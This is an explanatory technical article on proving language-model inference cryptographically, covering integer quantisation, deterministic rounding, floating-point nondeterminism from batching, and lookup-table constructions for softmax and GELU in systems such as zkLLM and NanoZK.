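# Integer arithmetic, rounding rules and lookup tables in verifiable transformer inference

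## Why a transformer is turned into integer arithmetic before it is proved

Verifiable inference means attaching evidence to a machine-learning model's output so that someone who did not run the model can check how the output was produced. It is needed because most people use large language models by sending a prompt to a company's server and getting text back, and they cannot tell from the text which model wrote it. The company may have run the model it advertises, or it may have run a smaller one, stored the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that define it) at a lower precision than advertised, or cut the answer short to save computing time. If the model picks its words partly at random, users also cannot tell whether the random choices were made fairly.

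A server could back its answer in several ways. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, names trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, statistical fingerprints of the computation, and cryptographic proofs. Only a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check it at any later time without holding the weights. Such a proof establishes one equation:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, W the weights and F the computation the model performs. The seed r is a number that determines every random choice, and the server must not be able to choose it. The prover runs the model and produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. The verifier does not need to have W, so the prover publishes a commitment beforehand. This is a short value computed from the weights, and it is infeasible to find a second set of weights that gives the same value. If the weights are public,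 anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates an answer one token at a time. Once the answer exists, a single pass over the prompt and answer gives the model's scores at every position. The prover therefore proves that pass and the token choices made from its scores, and need not repeat the slower token-by-token procedure.

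The equation must hold exactly, so F must always give the same y, down to the last bit, for the same W, x and r. Transformers as companies normally run them do not meet that condition.

### What one layer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with the same structure. Qwen2.5-32B, the open-weight model that Solberg uses as a running example, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each layer performs roughly these steps.

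| Step | What it computes | Only sums and products? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries | No: square root, division |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies each vector by three weight matrices | Yes |
| Attention scores | Takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and each earlier one | Yes |
| Softmax | Turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) | No: exponential, division |
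| Attention output | Adds up the values with those weights, then multiplies by a weight matrix | Yes |
| Second normalisation | Same as the first | No: square root, division |
| Feed-forward matrices | Multiply the vector up to a larger size and back down | Yes |
| Activation function | Applies a fixed curve between those matrices, such as SiLU, z / (1 + exp(−z)), or the similar GELU | No: exponential, division |

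The attention half and the feed-forward half each end by adding their result to their input vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token (152,064 in Qwen2.5-32B). Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, which requires comparing the scores, an operation that is also not a sum or a product.

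The table omits rounding because textbook descriptions of a transformer leave it out. But a computer rounds after almost every operation in the table, and this rounding needs as much care in a proof as the exponential does.

### Circuits, finite fields and lookups

To prove a computation, a designer first writes it as a circuit, which is a long list of equations that relate intermediate values using additions and multiplications, and some table lookups. The prover fills in the values, commits to them, and then convinces the verifier that every equation holds.

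The equations hold in a finite field, the integers from 0 to p − 1 with all arithmetic taken modulo a prime p. Solberg uses p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, which is 2,130,706,433, so that a value fits in one machine word. In the smaller field with p = 17, for example, 9 + 12 is 4, and half of 7 is 12, because 12 + 12 = 24, which leaves 7 modulo 17. A neural network would instead need half of 7 to be 3.5, or 3 with remainder 1. A field also has no notion of larger or smaller, so no single field equation can express "take the maximum" or "round down". Finally, an equation can hold modulo p but be false for ordinary integers, and a dishonest prover could exploit this unless the circuit bounds its values.

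Checking the equations one by one would take the verifier about as much work as running the model. Proof systems avoid this by treating each list of values as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a claim that is false somewhere will almost certainly fail at a random point. For a matrix product C = AB, the verifier draws a random point, which reduces the claim about all the entries of C to a claim about one sum of products, between a random combination of A's rows and a random combination of B's columns. The sumcheck protocol, from 1992, then proves that sum. When the sum has 2^n terms of degree d and the prover's total is wrong, the prover escapes detection with a probability of at most nd divided by the size of the field. A field of 2^31 elements is too small to keep this probability safely low, so Solberg draws the random points from an extension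 of it with about 2^124 elements.

The prover commits to its values before it learns the random points, because otherwise it could choose false values to fit them. To commit, it usually hashes the data in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one short hash remains. It derives each random point from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so it does not need to exchange messages with the verifier to get them.

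Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which can be proved efficiently in integer arithmetic. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes about mkn multiplications, but once the prover has the result, proving it correct takes a number of field operations proportional to mk + kn.

The exponential has no short equation over a field. The designer instead publishes a table that lists every admissible input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used stands in the table. A lookup argument does this for a whole list of pairs at once. In LogUp, the version Solberg adopts, the prover merges each pair (u, v) into a single field element a = u + βv, where β is random, and the two parties compare two sums at a random point Z:

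1/(Z − a₁) + 1/(Z − a₂) + … = m₁/(Z − t₁) + m₂/(Z − t₂) + …

The left side has one term for every lookup. The right side has one term for every row t of the table, and m counts how often the prover used that row. Suppose the table holds the numbers 1 to 5 and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. Both sides then equal 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5). If the prover had also used 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), and no choice of counts could make the right side match.

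### Fixed-point numbers and the rounding rule

Weights and activations (the intermediate vectors) are fractions, but a field contains only whole numbers. Real numbers are therefore usually stored in fixed-point form, as integer multiples of a fixed unit. With 8 fractional bits, the unit is 1/256. In these units, 1.37 is 350.72, which rounds to 351, and 0.4 is 102.4, which rounds to 102.

In units of 1/256, 1.37 rounds to 351 and 0.4 rounds to 102. Multiplying these integers gives 35,802 in units of 1/65,536, but the next step of the model takes inputs in units of 1/256. Dividing by 256 to convert gives 139.85. Rounding this to the nearest integer gives 140, or about 0.547, while truncating it gives 139, or about 0.543. The true product is 0.548, and either result is close enough for most purposes.

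If a proof circuit accepted two roundings of the same value, the prover could choose between them. Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 committed values in a proof of Qwen2.5-32B for one text of 16,384 tokens. A prover who could shift many of these values up or down by one unit could search for a combination that makes a different token score highest, and one changed token affects everything the model writes after it. The rounding rule therefore has to be public and give exactly one integer in every case.

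"Round to nearest" does not fully specify the result, because a tie such as 138.5 becomes 139 under one common convention and 138 under another, which rounds ties to the even neighbour. Solberg rescales by adding one half and rounding down. In integers, the worked example becomes 35,802 + 128 = 256 × 140 + 90, and a lookup shows that the remainder 90 lies between 0 and 255. Given that bound, 140 is the only quotient that satisfies the equation, provided nothing wraps around p.

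### Why floating-point results vary

Models normally run on floating-point numbers. Each number stores a limited count of significant digits and an exponent, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. A 32-bit float keeps 24 significant bits, so just above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, neighbouring floats are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2^24 has no effect, because 16,777,217 falls between two floats and the hardware rounds it back down. So (2^24 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 2^24 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. The order of addition can therefore change a floating-point total, which doesn't happen with integers.

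In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* connected this arithmetic with users' long-standing observation that hosted models answer the same prompt differently even under greedy decoding. The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and received 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

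Thinking Machines Lab attributed the variation in a model's outputs for the same input to batching. A server computes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the batch size influences which kernel, or small GPU program, it picks for each operation and how that kernel divides long sums among the GPU's cores. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens may stay in one piece when the server is busy but be split among four cores, 250 tokens each, when it is quiet. The two groupings round differently, which shifts the logits slightly and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The lab rejected the popular explanation that cores finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order, because a GPU that repeats one matrix product 1,000 times on the same data returns the same bits every time.

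In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) served the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, at three levels of load. The load alone changed the wording of 790 solutions and the final answer of 33 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the wording of 484 and the final answer of 16 on Llama-3.1-70B. These changes are a nuisance at worst for most users, but they invalidate a claim of the form y = F(W, x, r), because the equation would be true at one load and false at another.

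Floating-point inference can still be deterministic. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified inference software repeatedly and obtained identical bits whenever the GPU type, the weights, the software versions, the division of the model among GPUs, and the batch size stayed fixed. The contents of neighbouring requests never affected the output. The only randomness in these tests came from a few kernels for integer-compressed weights, in which the cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

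In a later case, described in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a rerun within the same process on an NVIDIA GH200, using the common 16-bit format BF16, matched the first run bit for bit at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic setting did not fix this. The cause was one attention kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and the reruns agreed completely when that kernel was switched off. Cankaya's list of conditions therefore holds for the software tested but may not hold elsewhere.

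So a floating-point engine usually does compute a function, but one with more inputs than W, x and r. Xin and colleagues list the extra inputs as the deployment (the engine, its build, the GPU and the degree of parallelism) and the state of the batch, which includes whatever the server has cached from earlier requests. The client can at best ask about the deployment, and it has no information about the batch.

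### Deterministic serving and its cost

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else the server is processing, so the batch no longer affects the result. One way to do this is to always cut an attention sum into pieces of 256 tokens and let the number of pieces vary. Thinking Machines Lab published a set of these kernels and tested them in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, where 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds in the standard mode and 42 in the deterministic one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a rival engine, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

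Other tests found larger losses. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed determinism to ten that did not cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%, because every request had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74%. Both propose ways to avoid the slower kernels. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, checks them under a fixed order of addition and rolls back any mismatch. CoRun keeps the fast kernels and pads the batches to a constant shape.

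The slowdown from making inference deterministic has since shrunk considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels across training and inference with minimal overhead. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the engine chooses among kernels by batch size. Their system, Detent, fixes only the few values through which the batch affects that choice. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. The outputs match only within one deployment, one model and one set of fixed values, and the speed depends on tuning those values to the expected traffic. vLLM's documentation page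 *Batch Invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA GPUs as well as AMD and Intel hardware.

How well the built-in modes work depends on the model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call an inference system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt, initial sampler state and configuration always receive bit-identical logits at every output position that both reach. This must hold however the server batches requests or splits a long prompt into chunks, and whether or not it reuses cached work. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration of vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons in each category, and the logits from vLLM's mode didn't match in any of the 90 cases that varied the chunk size. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant on two other models. The findings are compatible, since Gemma3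 triggers kernel variants that depend on the length of the other texts in the batch.

Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. A machine-checked proof shows that scheduling and caching cannot alter its logits, provided the GPU kernels have certain properties, which a second tool verifies. The engine runs on a single GPU and is slower than the standard modes of both production engines. The proof covers only the software, so a client still has to trust the provider's claim that the server ran it.

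### Three reasons for integers

If a provider serves its model deterministically, an auditor who holds the weights and the same hardware can repeat a request and compare the bits. In principle, the auditor doesn't even need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors, and for one attention block of Qwen3-4B, over 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Most proof systems, however, replace the floating-point computation with an integer model. This step, called quantisation, replaces the floats with numbers of few bits, and each group of numbers has a scale. Discussions tend to lump together the reasons for doing this, though some are stronger than others.

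Proof systems work on field elements, not floats. A circuit can still represent floats, but each addition then involves comparing exponents, shifting, normalising and rounding, with checks on every part. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared proving times for the weight matrices of one layer of Qwen2.5-14B and one input token. They estimated 33.87 hours for the floating-point version and measured 95 seconds for the integer one, a ratio of more than 1,200. They extrapolated the floating-point time from eight output columns per matrix and ran the two versions on different proof systems, so the ratio reflects differences in software as well as number format. Even if the ratio is ten times too high, the integer version is still over a hundred times faster to prove.

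The function must also be exact. In a standard engine, floating-point results change with the kernel, the batch shape and the order of summation, which Solberg gives as a reason to abandon floats. Some engines now avoid this with a few per cent of overhead in good cases, so exactness alone does not require integers. Integers do allow a shorter definition of the function, because an exact definition of a floating-point result has to include the chip's behaviour. For instance, the matrix units on NVIDIA's A100 align a group of products to the largest exponent among them and cut off whatever falls outside a 26-bit window. The chips' exponential instruction departs slightly from correct rounding, and to imitate it Cankaya had to record its output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. An integer sum is the same on any machine and in any order, so the server can add in whichever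 order is fastest without changing F.

Small integers also take less time to prove, but the time changes in steps rather than steadily. Yoon and colleagues varied the precision of weights and activations in GPT-2 models up to 16 bits and saw almost no change in proving time, because the number of operations in the circuit stayed the same. Shrinking the tables for GELU and the softmax exponential from 2^16 rows to 2^8 left the time at 103 to 105 seconds, but enlarging them to 2^24 rows raised it to 266 seconds.

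Ordinary arithmetic takes sharply more work to prove once values outgrow the field. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers stays below 2^29, so it fits in a field with a 31-bit prime modulus. With 16-bit integers, the sum of just two products can exceed that modulus, and the designer must then split each value across several field elements or use a larger field. zkLLM (2024), an early proof system for language models, uses a field large enough for any intermediate value, which makes arithmetic on every value slower.

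Whichever reason matters most, the provider has to serve the integer model. A proof about F is of no use to a client whose text came from the floating-point original, because the two models do not always choose the same token.

### Integer-only inference before proofs

The arithmetic is older than its use in proofs. In 2018 Benoit Jacob and colleagues at Google described how to run a neural network entirely on integer hardware, such as that in a mobile phone. They represented a real number as S(q − Z), where q is an 8-bit integer, S is a scale and Z is the integer that stands for zero. They summed products in 32-bit integers, then rescaled the total to 8 bits. I-BERT (2021) extended integer-only inference to a transformer, using polynomial approximations for GELU and the softmax exponential and an integer method for the square root in normalisation. Both methods were designed for speed and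 low power consumption, not to guard against a dishonest operator.

Yoon and colleagues trace the number format of several proof systems, including zkLLM, to the 2018 scheme. But some techniques from fast inference transfer badly to proof systems. An engine built for speed can compute a new scale for every input, while a circuit normally has to be complete before the input arrives, so Yoon and colleagues call for scales and tables that do not depend on the input. Solberg partly departs from this by giving each row of activations its own power-of-two scale at run time. The proof must then also cover the rule that selects the scale, which is to use the smallest exponent at which the row fits into 8 bits. For the curved functions, most proof systems have replaced I-BERT's polynomials with published tables, because the work of proving lookups depends on the table's length and the number of lookups,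 regardless of the function's shape.

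## Softmax and GELU as lookup tables in zkLLM and NanoZK

The most direct way to prove an activation function such as GELU is to publish a table of its rounded output for every possible quantised input. For example, suppose inputs and outputs are measured in units of 1/256. An input of 1 is then 256 units, and GELU(1) is about 0.8413, or 215.4 units, so the table contains the row (256, 215).

Such a table has 256 rows for 8-bit inputs, 65,536 for 16-bit inputs and 16,777,216 for 24-bit inputs. The inputs tend to be wide because they come straight from a matrix product, which multiplies the units of its two factors. If both factors are in units of 1/2^16, the product is in units of 1/2^32, and a table covering only the range from −8 to 8 would need 2^36 rows, about 69 billion.

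*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) avoids this by rounding first. Its example is ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The prover writes the product Z as γZ′ + R, where γ is the factor to divide out, and proves two lookups. One shows that the remainder R lies between −γ/2 and γ/2 − 1. The other finds Z′ in a table of B rounded inputs and their outputs. Together the tables have γ + B rows, whereas a single table for both steps would have γB. If γ and B are both 65,536, that is 131,072 rows instead of 4.3 billion.

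Softmax is harder to tabulate because each output depends on the whole row of scores. With 8-bit scores, a table for rows of two has 65,536 entries, a table for rows of three has 16.8 million, and a table for rows of 128 would need 2^1024. A proof system therefore has to break softmax into functions of a single number.

### The lookup argument in zkLLM

zkLLM was the first proof system designed specifically for large language models. Sun and colleagues had in mind an AI company that answers a regulator's prompts but keeps its weights secret, so the proof is zero-knowledge: it reveals nothing about the weights except that the committed model produced the answer. They ran it on models of up to 13 billion parameters. An earlier system, zkML, ran out of memory on the same hardware above 1.5 billion.

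Its lookup argument, tlookup, compares the same two sums of fractions as LogUp, at a random point β. Call the looked-up values S₁ to S_D and the table rows T₁ to T_N, with m again counting the uses of each row. The prover also commits to two lists, A and B, which should contain the inverses 1/(β + Sᵢ) and 1/(β + Tⱼ). Three conditions have to hold:

A₁ + … + A_D = m₁B₁ + … + m_N B_N

Aᵢ(β + Sᵢ) = 1 for every i

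Bⱼ(β + Tⱼ) = 1 for every j

The first condition compares the two sums. The other two confirm that A and B contain inverses. A circuit cannot divide, but it can check that a number times its claimed inverse is 1. A random combination turns all three conditions into one sum, which is proved with the sumcheck protocol.

A value missing from the table passes the lookup check with a probability of roughly DN divided by the size of the field, where D is the number of values looked up and N is the number of rows in the table. One attention head over 2,048 tokens produces 2^22 scores. With a table of 2^16 rows and zkLLM's field of about 2^254 elements, the probability is around 2^−216.

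None of these steps depends on the order of the values, so a GPU can compute all the inverses at once. Earlier lookup arguments mostly processed their data in sequence, which suits a GPU poorly. The prover's total work grows in proportion to D, as long as the table isn't much longer than the list of lookups.

### Softmax without a division

Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. zkLLM uses this property to get rid of the division. For scores s₁ to s_n, the prover subtracts

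ẑ = ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n))

Then exp(sᵢ − ẑ) equals exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax weight. The circuit only has to evaluate one exponential per score.

The prover computes ẑ outside the circuit. The proof uses another table of permitted totals to show that the resulting weights add up to about 1, rather than checking the logarithm with an equation. The total is rarely exactly 1 because ẑ must be a whole number of units. In a row of two scores that are both 0, ẑ is ln 2, or 177.4 units of 1/256. Rounding it to 177 makes each weight 0.5009 and the total 1.0017.

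This tolerance leaves the prover some choice of shift. A slightly different shift multiplies every weight in the row by the same factor, and the proof still passes if the total stays inside the permitted band. Sun and colleagues tie the band to their bound on the softmax error, and report an error of about 1%. They resolve the scores to 2^−16, so a band of 1% on either side admits roughly 1,300 different shifts. zkLLM therefore proves that each softmax row is accurate to within a tolerance, but does not single out one integer result as a public rounding rule would. A prover could in principle search for a combination of shifts that changes a token. Sun and colleagues do not examine how well such a search would work.

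### Splitting the exponential into digits

After the shift, no exponent is meaningfully above zero, so the circuit needs exp(−x) only for non-negative x. The range of x is too wide for one table, so zkLLM splits x into digits and uses the rule exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b).

Take x = 300 in units of 1/256. Since 300 = 256 + 44,

exp(−300/256) = exp(−1) × exp(−44/256) ≈ 0.3679 × 0.8421 ≈ 0.310

One table lists exp(−h) for the 256 possible values of the high digit h, and another lists exp(−l/256) for the 256 values of the low digit l. These 512 rows replace a single table of 65,536 rows. The circuit checks that the two digits together represent x, that each digit and its output form a row of the right table, and that the product of the outputs equals the claimed result.

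Rounding now happens once per table. If both tables give outputs in units of 1/256, they return 94 and 216, whose product is 20,304 in units of 1/65,536. The exact value is 20,302.1, so the rounding error is very small here. But exp(−6) is 0.63 of a unit and rounds to 1, an error of more than half the exact value. Sun and colleagues therefore give each table its own output scale, with finer units for tables whose exponentials can be very small. They keep the product of the scales fixed and choose the scales so that the smallest entry in every table has the same worst-case relative error.

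For the most significant digits, where any non-zero value makes the result negligible, zkLLM uses a table that returns 1 for zero and 0 for everything else. For the least significant digits, whose exponentials are always close to 1, zkLLM uses exactly 1 and only checks that each digit is in range.

In zkLLM's experiments, two successive multiplications left the softmax inputs in units of 1/2^64. Sun and colleagues split each input into five 16-bit digits, each with its own table of 65,536 rows. A single table for all 80 bits would have needed about 10^24 rows. The three lowest digits together amount to less than 2^−16, which changes the exponential by under 0.002%, so zkLLM omits their effect. The fourth digit covers the rest of the fraction, and the fifth covers the whole-number part. Older proof systems split such numbers into single bits, which would mean 80 pieces per input instead of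 five.

### Error and results

The error bound for a softmax row covers the sum of the absolute errors of its weights. It combines the rounding of the shift, the rounding of the table entries, and the small weights that the top digits set to zero. With the best choice of cutoff and scales, Sun and colleagues show that the bound grows as

q × (n/θ)^(1/(q + 1))

Here q is the number of digits whose tables hold real exponentials, n is the length of the row, and θ is the output scale, so that a weight of 1 is stored as θ. If n/θ is one millionth, the error is 0.001 with one such digit and 0.02 with two, ignoring constant factors. Splitting the exponential across more digits shortens the tables but reduces accuracy. Longer rows also increase the error, because many tiny discarded weights can add up.

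With the settings above, the error was about 0.01, which Sun and colleagues compare to the rounding error of 16-bit floating-point numbers. They proved Llama-2-13B's inference on 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 GPU. The proof was 188 kB and took 3.95 seconds to check. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528 for Llama-2-13B and from 26.56 to 26.65 for the smallest model, OPT-125M. These integer models kept 16 fractional bits for both weights and activations, so the results provide little evidence about models quantised to 8 bits.

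zkLLM has no table for GELU itself. It uses the approximation GELU(z) ≈ z × sigmoid(1.702z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The sigmoid is the first entry of the softmax of the pair (z, 0), so the digit tables serve for this as well. The approximation alters the curve slightly before any rounding takes place: at z = 2, GELU is 1.954 and the substitute is 1.936. The perplexity results do not test this change, because the OPT models use ReLU and Llama 2 uses SwiGLU, a variant built on SiLU. For SwiGLU the sigmoid formula is exact.

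### Powers of two instead of digits

In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Yunxiao Wang (2025) splits the exponential differently. Since exp(−x) = 2^(−x log₂ e), the circuit can multiply x by log₂ e, about 1.4427, and separate the result into a whole number k and a fraction f. A table supplies 2^(−f), and shifting the binary digits of that value right by k places divides it by 2^k.

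For x = 300/256, the product is 1.6907, so k = 1 and f = 0.6907. The table gives 2^(−0.6907) ≈ 0.6196, and halving it gives 0.310 again. In whole units of 1/256, the table returns 159, and shifting that right by one bit gives 79, or 0.309.

This method needs only one short table, and x can be arbitrarily large because the whole-number part never goes through a table. The sigmoid inside SiLU uses the same kind of table. However, the circuit needs more arithmetic around the lookup. The multiplication by log₂ e needs its own rounding, k differs from score to score, and each score still needs a division by the row's total, which zkLLM avoids. Only the leading bits of f index the table, so its length also limits the precision. With 256 entries, neighbouring outputs differ by about 0.27%.

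Wang applied the method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed individual components rather than a complete proof. One component, which encodes word positions in the queries, took 19,275 seconds (more than five hours) on a workstation.

### NanoZK's tables and their errors

*NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) follows the usual steps of softmax more closely. The circuit subtracts the row's largest score from every score, looks up the exponential of each difference, adds up the exponentials, looks up the reciprocal of the total, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal. GELU or SiLU takes one lookup per value, and the inverse square root in normalisation takes one per vector.

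Each function nominally has a 16-bit table with 65,536 entries. According to an appendix, 65,536 is the number of possible outputs, and the implementation stores only 1,024 or 2,048 points per function and interpolates linearly between them. Wang measured the errors of GELU, SiLU and the inverse square root on 100,000 sampled inputs. The softmax error figure comes from 496,000 output probabilities, computed from rows of 8 to 128 scores.

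| Function | Input range | Stored points | Mean relative error | 99th percentile of relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | −8 to 0 | 1,024 | – | – | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole softmax |
| Reciprocal (softmax) | 1/128 to the row length | 1,024 | – | – | included above |
| GELU | −6 to 6 | 2,048 | 0.026% | 0.158% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SiLU | −6 to 6 | 2,048 | 0.021% | 0.158% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
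| Inverse square root | just above 0 to 64 | 1,024 | 0.003% | 0.034% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Interpolation adds very little error. The stored points for the exponential are 1/128 apart, so −301/256 falls halfway between two of them. The straight line gives 0.308580 there, and the true value is 0.308578. The standard error bound, one eighth of the squared spacing times the largest second derivative, is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ over the whole range. Wang states a looser bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

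The lower end of the range could cause more trouble, because NanoZK treats every difference below −8 as −8. Even a completely irrelevant token therefore gets an exponential of 0.000335 instead of nearly zero. Suppose one score in a row of 128 is far above all the others. The exponentials of the other 127 add up to 0.043, compared with 1 for the highest score, so those tokens together receive about 4% of the attention. In a row of 2,048 scores, the other 2,047 would receive about 41%. zkLLM avoids this problem by setting such values to zero. Wang's softmax and perplexity tests used rows of at most 128 scores, where the effect is still small, so they do not show how the table would perform on long texts.

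In a separate experiment, Wang tested whether errors build up from layer to layer. In a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, the tables replaced the exact functions in one layer, then in more, up to all 12. The root-mean-square error of the output rose from 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one layer to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with 12, less than a threefold increase. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and approximate outputs, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, stayed below 10⁻⁸.

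Wang attributes the absorption of errors to the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Chance alone could produce similar growth, because independent errors partly cancel, and 12 of equal size would add up to about √12, or 3.5, times a single one.

*A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) gives a more general condition for errors to stay small in deep models. In transformers that normalise the input of each half-layer, the only data-dependent factor that can amplify an error is the normalisation's division by σ, the spread of a vector's entries. If σ stays above some minimum on typical inputs, one fixed precision is enough at any depth. Whether σ stays above such a minimum has to be measured for each network.

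The perplexity tests found a relative change below 10⁻⁴, the limit of the measurement, in all six combinations of model and text collection. For GPT-2-small on WikiText-2, perplexity was 29.41 with both the exact functions and the tables. The main text lists GPT-2, GPT-2-medium and TinyLlama, each on two text collections. The appendix lists a different set of six: three with GPT-2-small, one with GPT-2-medium, one with a toy model trained on Shakespeare, and one with a single layer of LLaMA-7B, which has no perplexity figure. The largest complete model on either list is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *NANOZK*, states that the tables preserve perplexity exactly, but a measurement with limited resolution cannot establish this.

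For comparison, Wang also replaced the tables with degree-7 polynomials, and perplexity rose by 106 to 136%. This is a weak baseline, as Wang acknowledges, because systems built around polynomials tune the degree and input range together and degrade the model far less.

The proofs covered still smaller models. Wang measured the proof of a whole layer only up to vectors of 128 numbers, where it took 94 seconds on a CPU, and projected the time for GPT-2-small, whose vectors have 768. Sun and colleagues used tables of 2^16 rows in zkLLM, and those tables exist in full in the proof, whereas NanoZK stores at most 2,048 points. Wang's comparison of the two systems instead describes zkLLM's tables as 8-bit and NanoZK's as having 256 times as many entries.

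### The verifier has to know the table

A lookup argument proves only that certain pairs occur in a certain table. If the prover could supply its own table for GELU, every lookup would pass even if the table's values were wrong. The prover could fill the output column with zeros, which would switch off most of the feed-forward half of every layer and save the work of computing it. Or it could change a single row so that a rare input produces an enormous output, and use that input as a hidden trigger.

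In *zkLLMPoT*, a developer proves how well a committed model scores on texts that an auditor chooses afterwards. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that letting the prover choose a lookup table would also let it choose the activation function, so their auditor recomputes every table instead of accepting a committed version from the prover. This includes the digit tables for softmax, which follow the same design as zkLLM's. In zkLLM, both parties know the tables from the start, and a setup step commits to them without any hiding, so the verifier can repeat it. The extra work is small because the verifier needs the table's value at only one random point at the end of the protocol, which takes a single pass over the rows.

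Recomputing a table requires a rule that gives the same integers on every machine. "Round GELU(x) to the nearest integer" is such a rule in principle, but mathematical libraries can differ in the last digits of functions such as tanh, so an entry very close to a rounding boundary may come out one unit higher on one machine than on another. This could happen with NanoZK's sample code, which fills its GELU table using ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A designer can prevent this by publishing the finished table or its hash. The rest of the lookup procedure must also be public, including the input range, the treatment of inputs outside it, and any interpolation between entries.

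### What a longer table costs

A lookup takes the same amount of work for every function. In tlookup, for example, the prover computes one inverse for each looked-up value and one for each table row, whatever numbers they contain. Jo proves a general version of this for a family of lookup arguments that represent each lookup as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen row. In these arguments, the work per lookup depends only on which rows the prover reads. Looking up a smooth function, a symmetric one or one close to a simple polynomial therefore takes as much work as looking up a jagged one. The function's structure can reduce only the secondary work that the prover does once per proof for the table itself.

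Each additional degree in a polynomial approximation requires another multiplication per value. For a feed-forward block with 128 tokens and 2,048 intermediate values per token, Wang counts 262,144 GELU lookups, compared with about 1.83 million multiplications for a polynomial of degree 7.

The designer can still reduce the address width (the number of bits that select a row). Jo reports that narrower addresses speed up proving and give bit-identical results. zkLLM also narrows the address by splitting the input into digits, which the structure of the exponential makes possible. Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), two 8-bit lookups can replace one 16-bit lookup. GELU has no such rule, so zkLLM uses the sigmoid and NanoZK shortens the table by interpolation.

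The prover does work once for each table row and once for each lookup, so the length of the table matters mainly when it is large compared with the number of lookups. One attention head over 2,048 tokens looks up about 4.2 million exponentials, or 64 for every row of a 65,536-row table. A table of 2^24 rows would have four times as many rows as there are lookups. This fits the GPT-2 timings of Yoon and colleagues, in which only the tables of 2^24 rows slowed the proof noticeably.

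The number of lookups is often the larger problem, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length. Liang and colleagues measured the proving time of each operation in four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 512 tokens, and softmax alone took 56 to 64% of the total.

In very small circuits, the lookup table accounts for most of the proving time instead. Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues tested EZKL, a general tool for proving neural networks, on a toy feed-forward layer with 8 inputs, 16 intermediate values and 8 outputs (*Towards Quantization-Native Zero-Knowledge Verification for INT4 Large Language Model Inference*). Proving took 0.90 seconds with a table of 128 rows, 1.98 seconds with 1,024 and 20.19 seconds with 16,384. The layer applies its activation function only 16 times, so it leaves nearly all the rows of the longest table unused.

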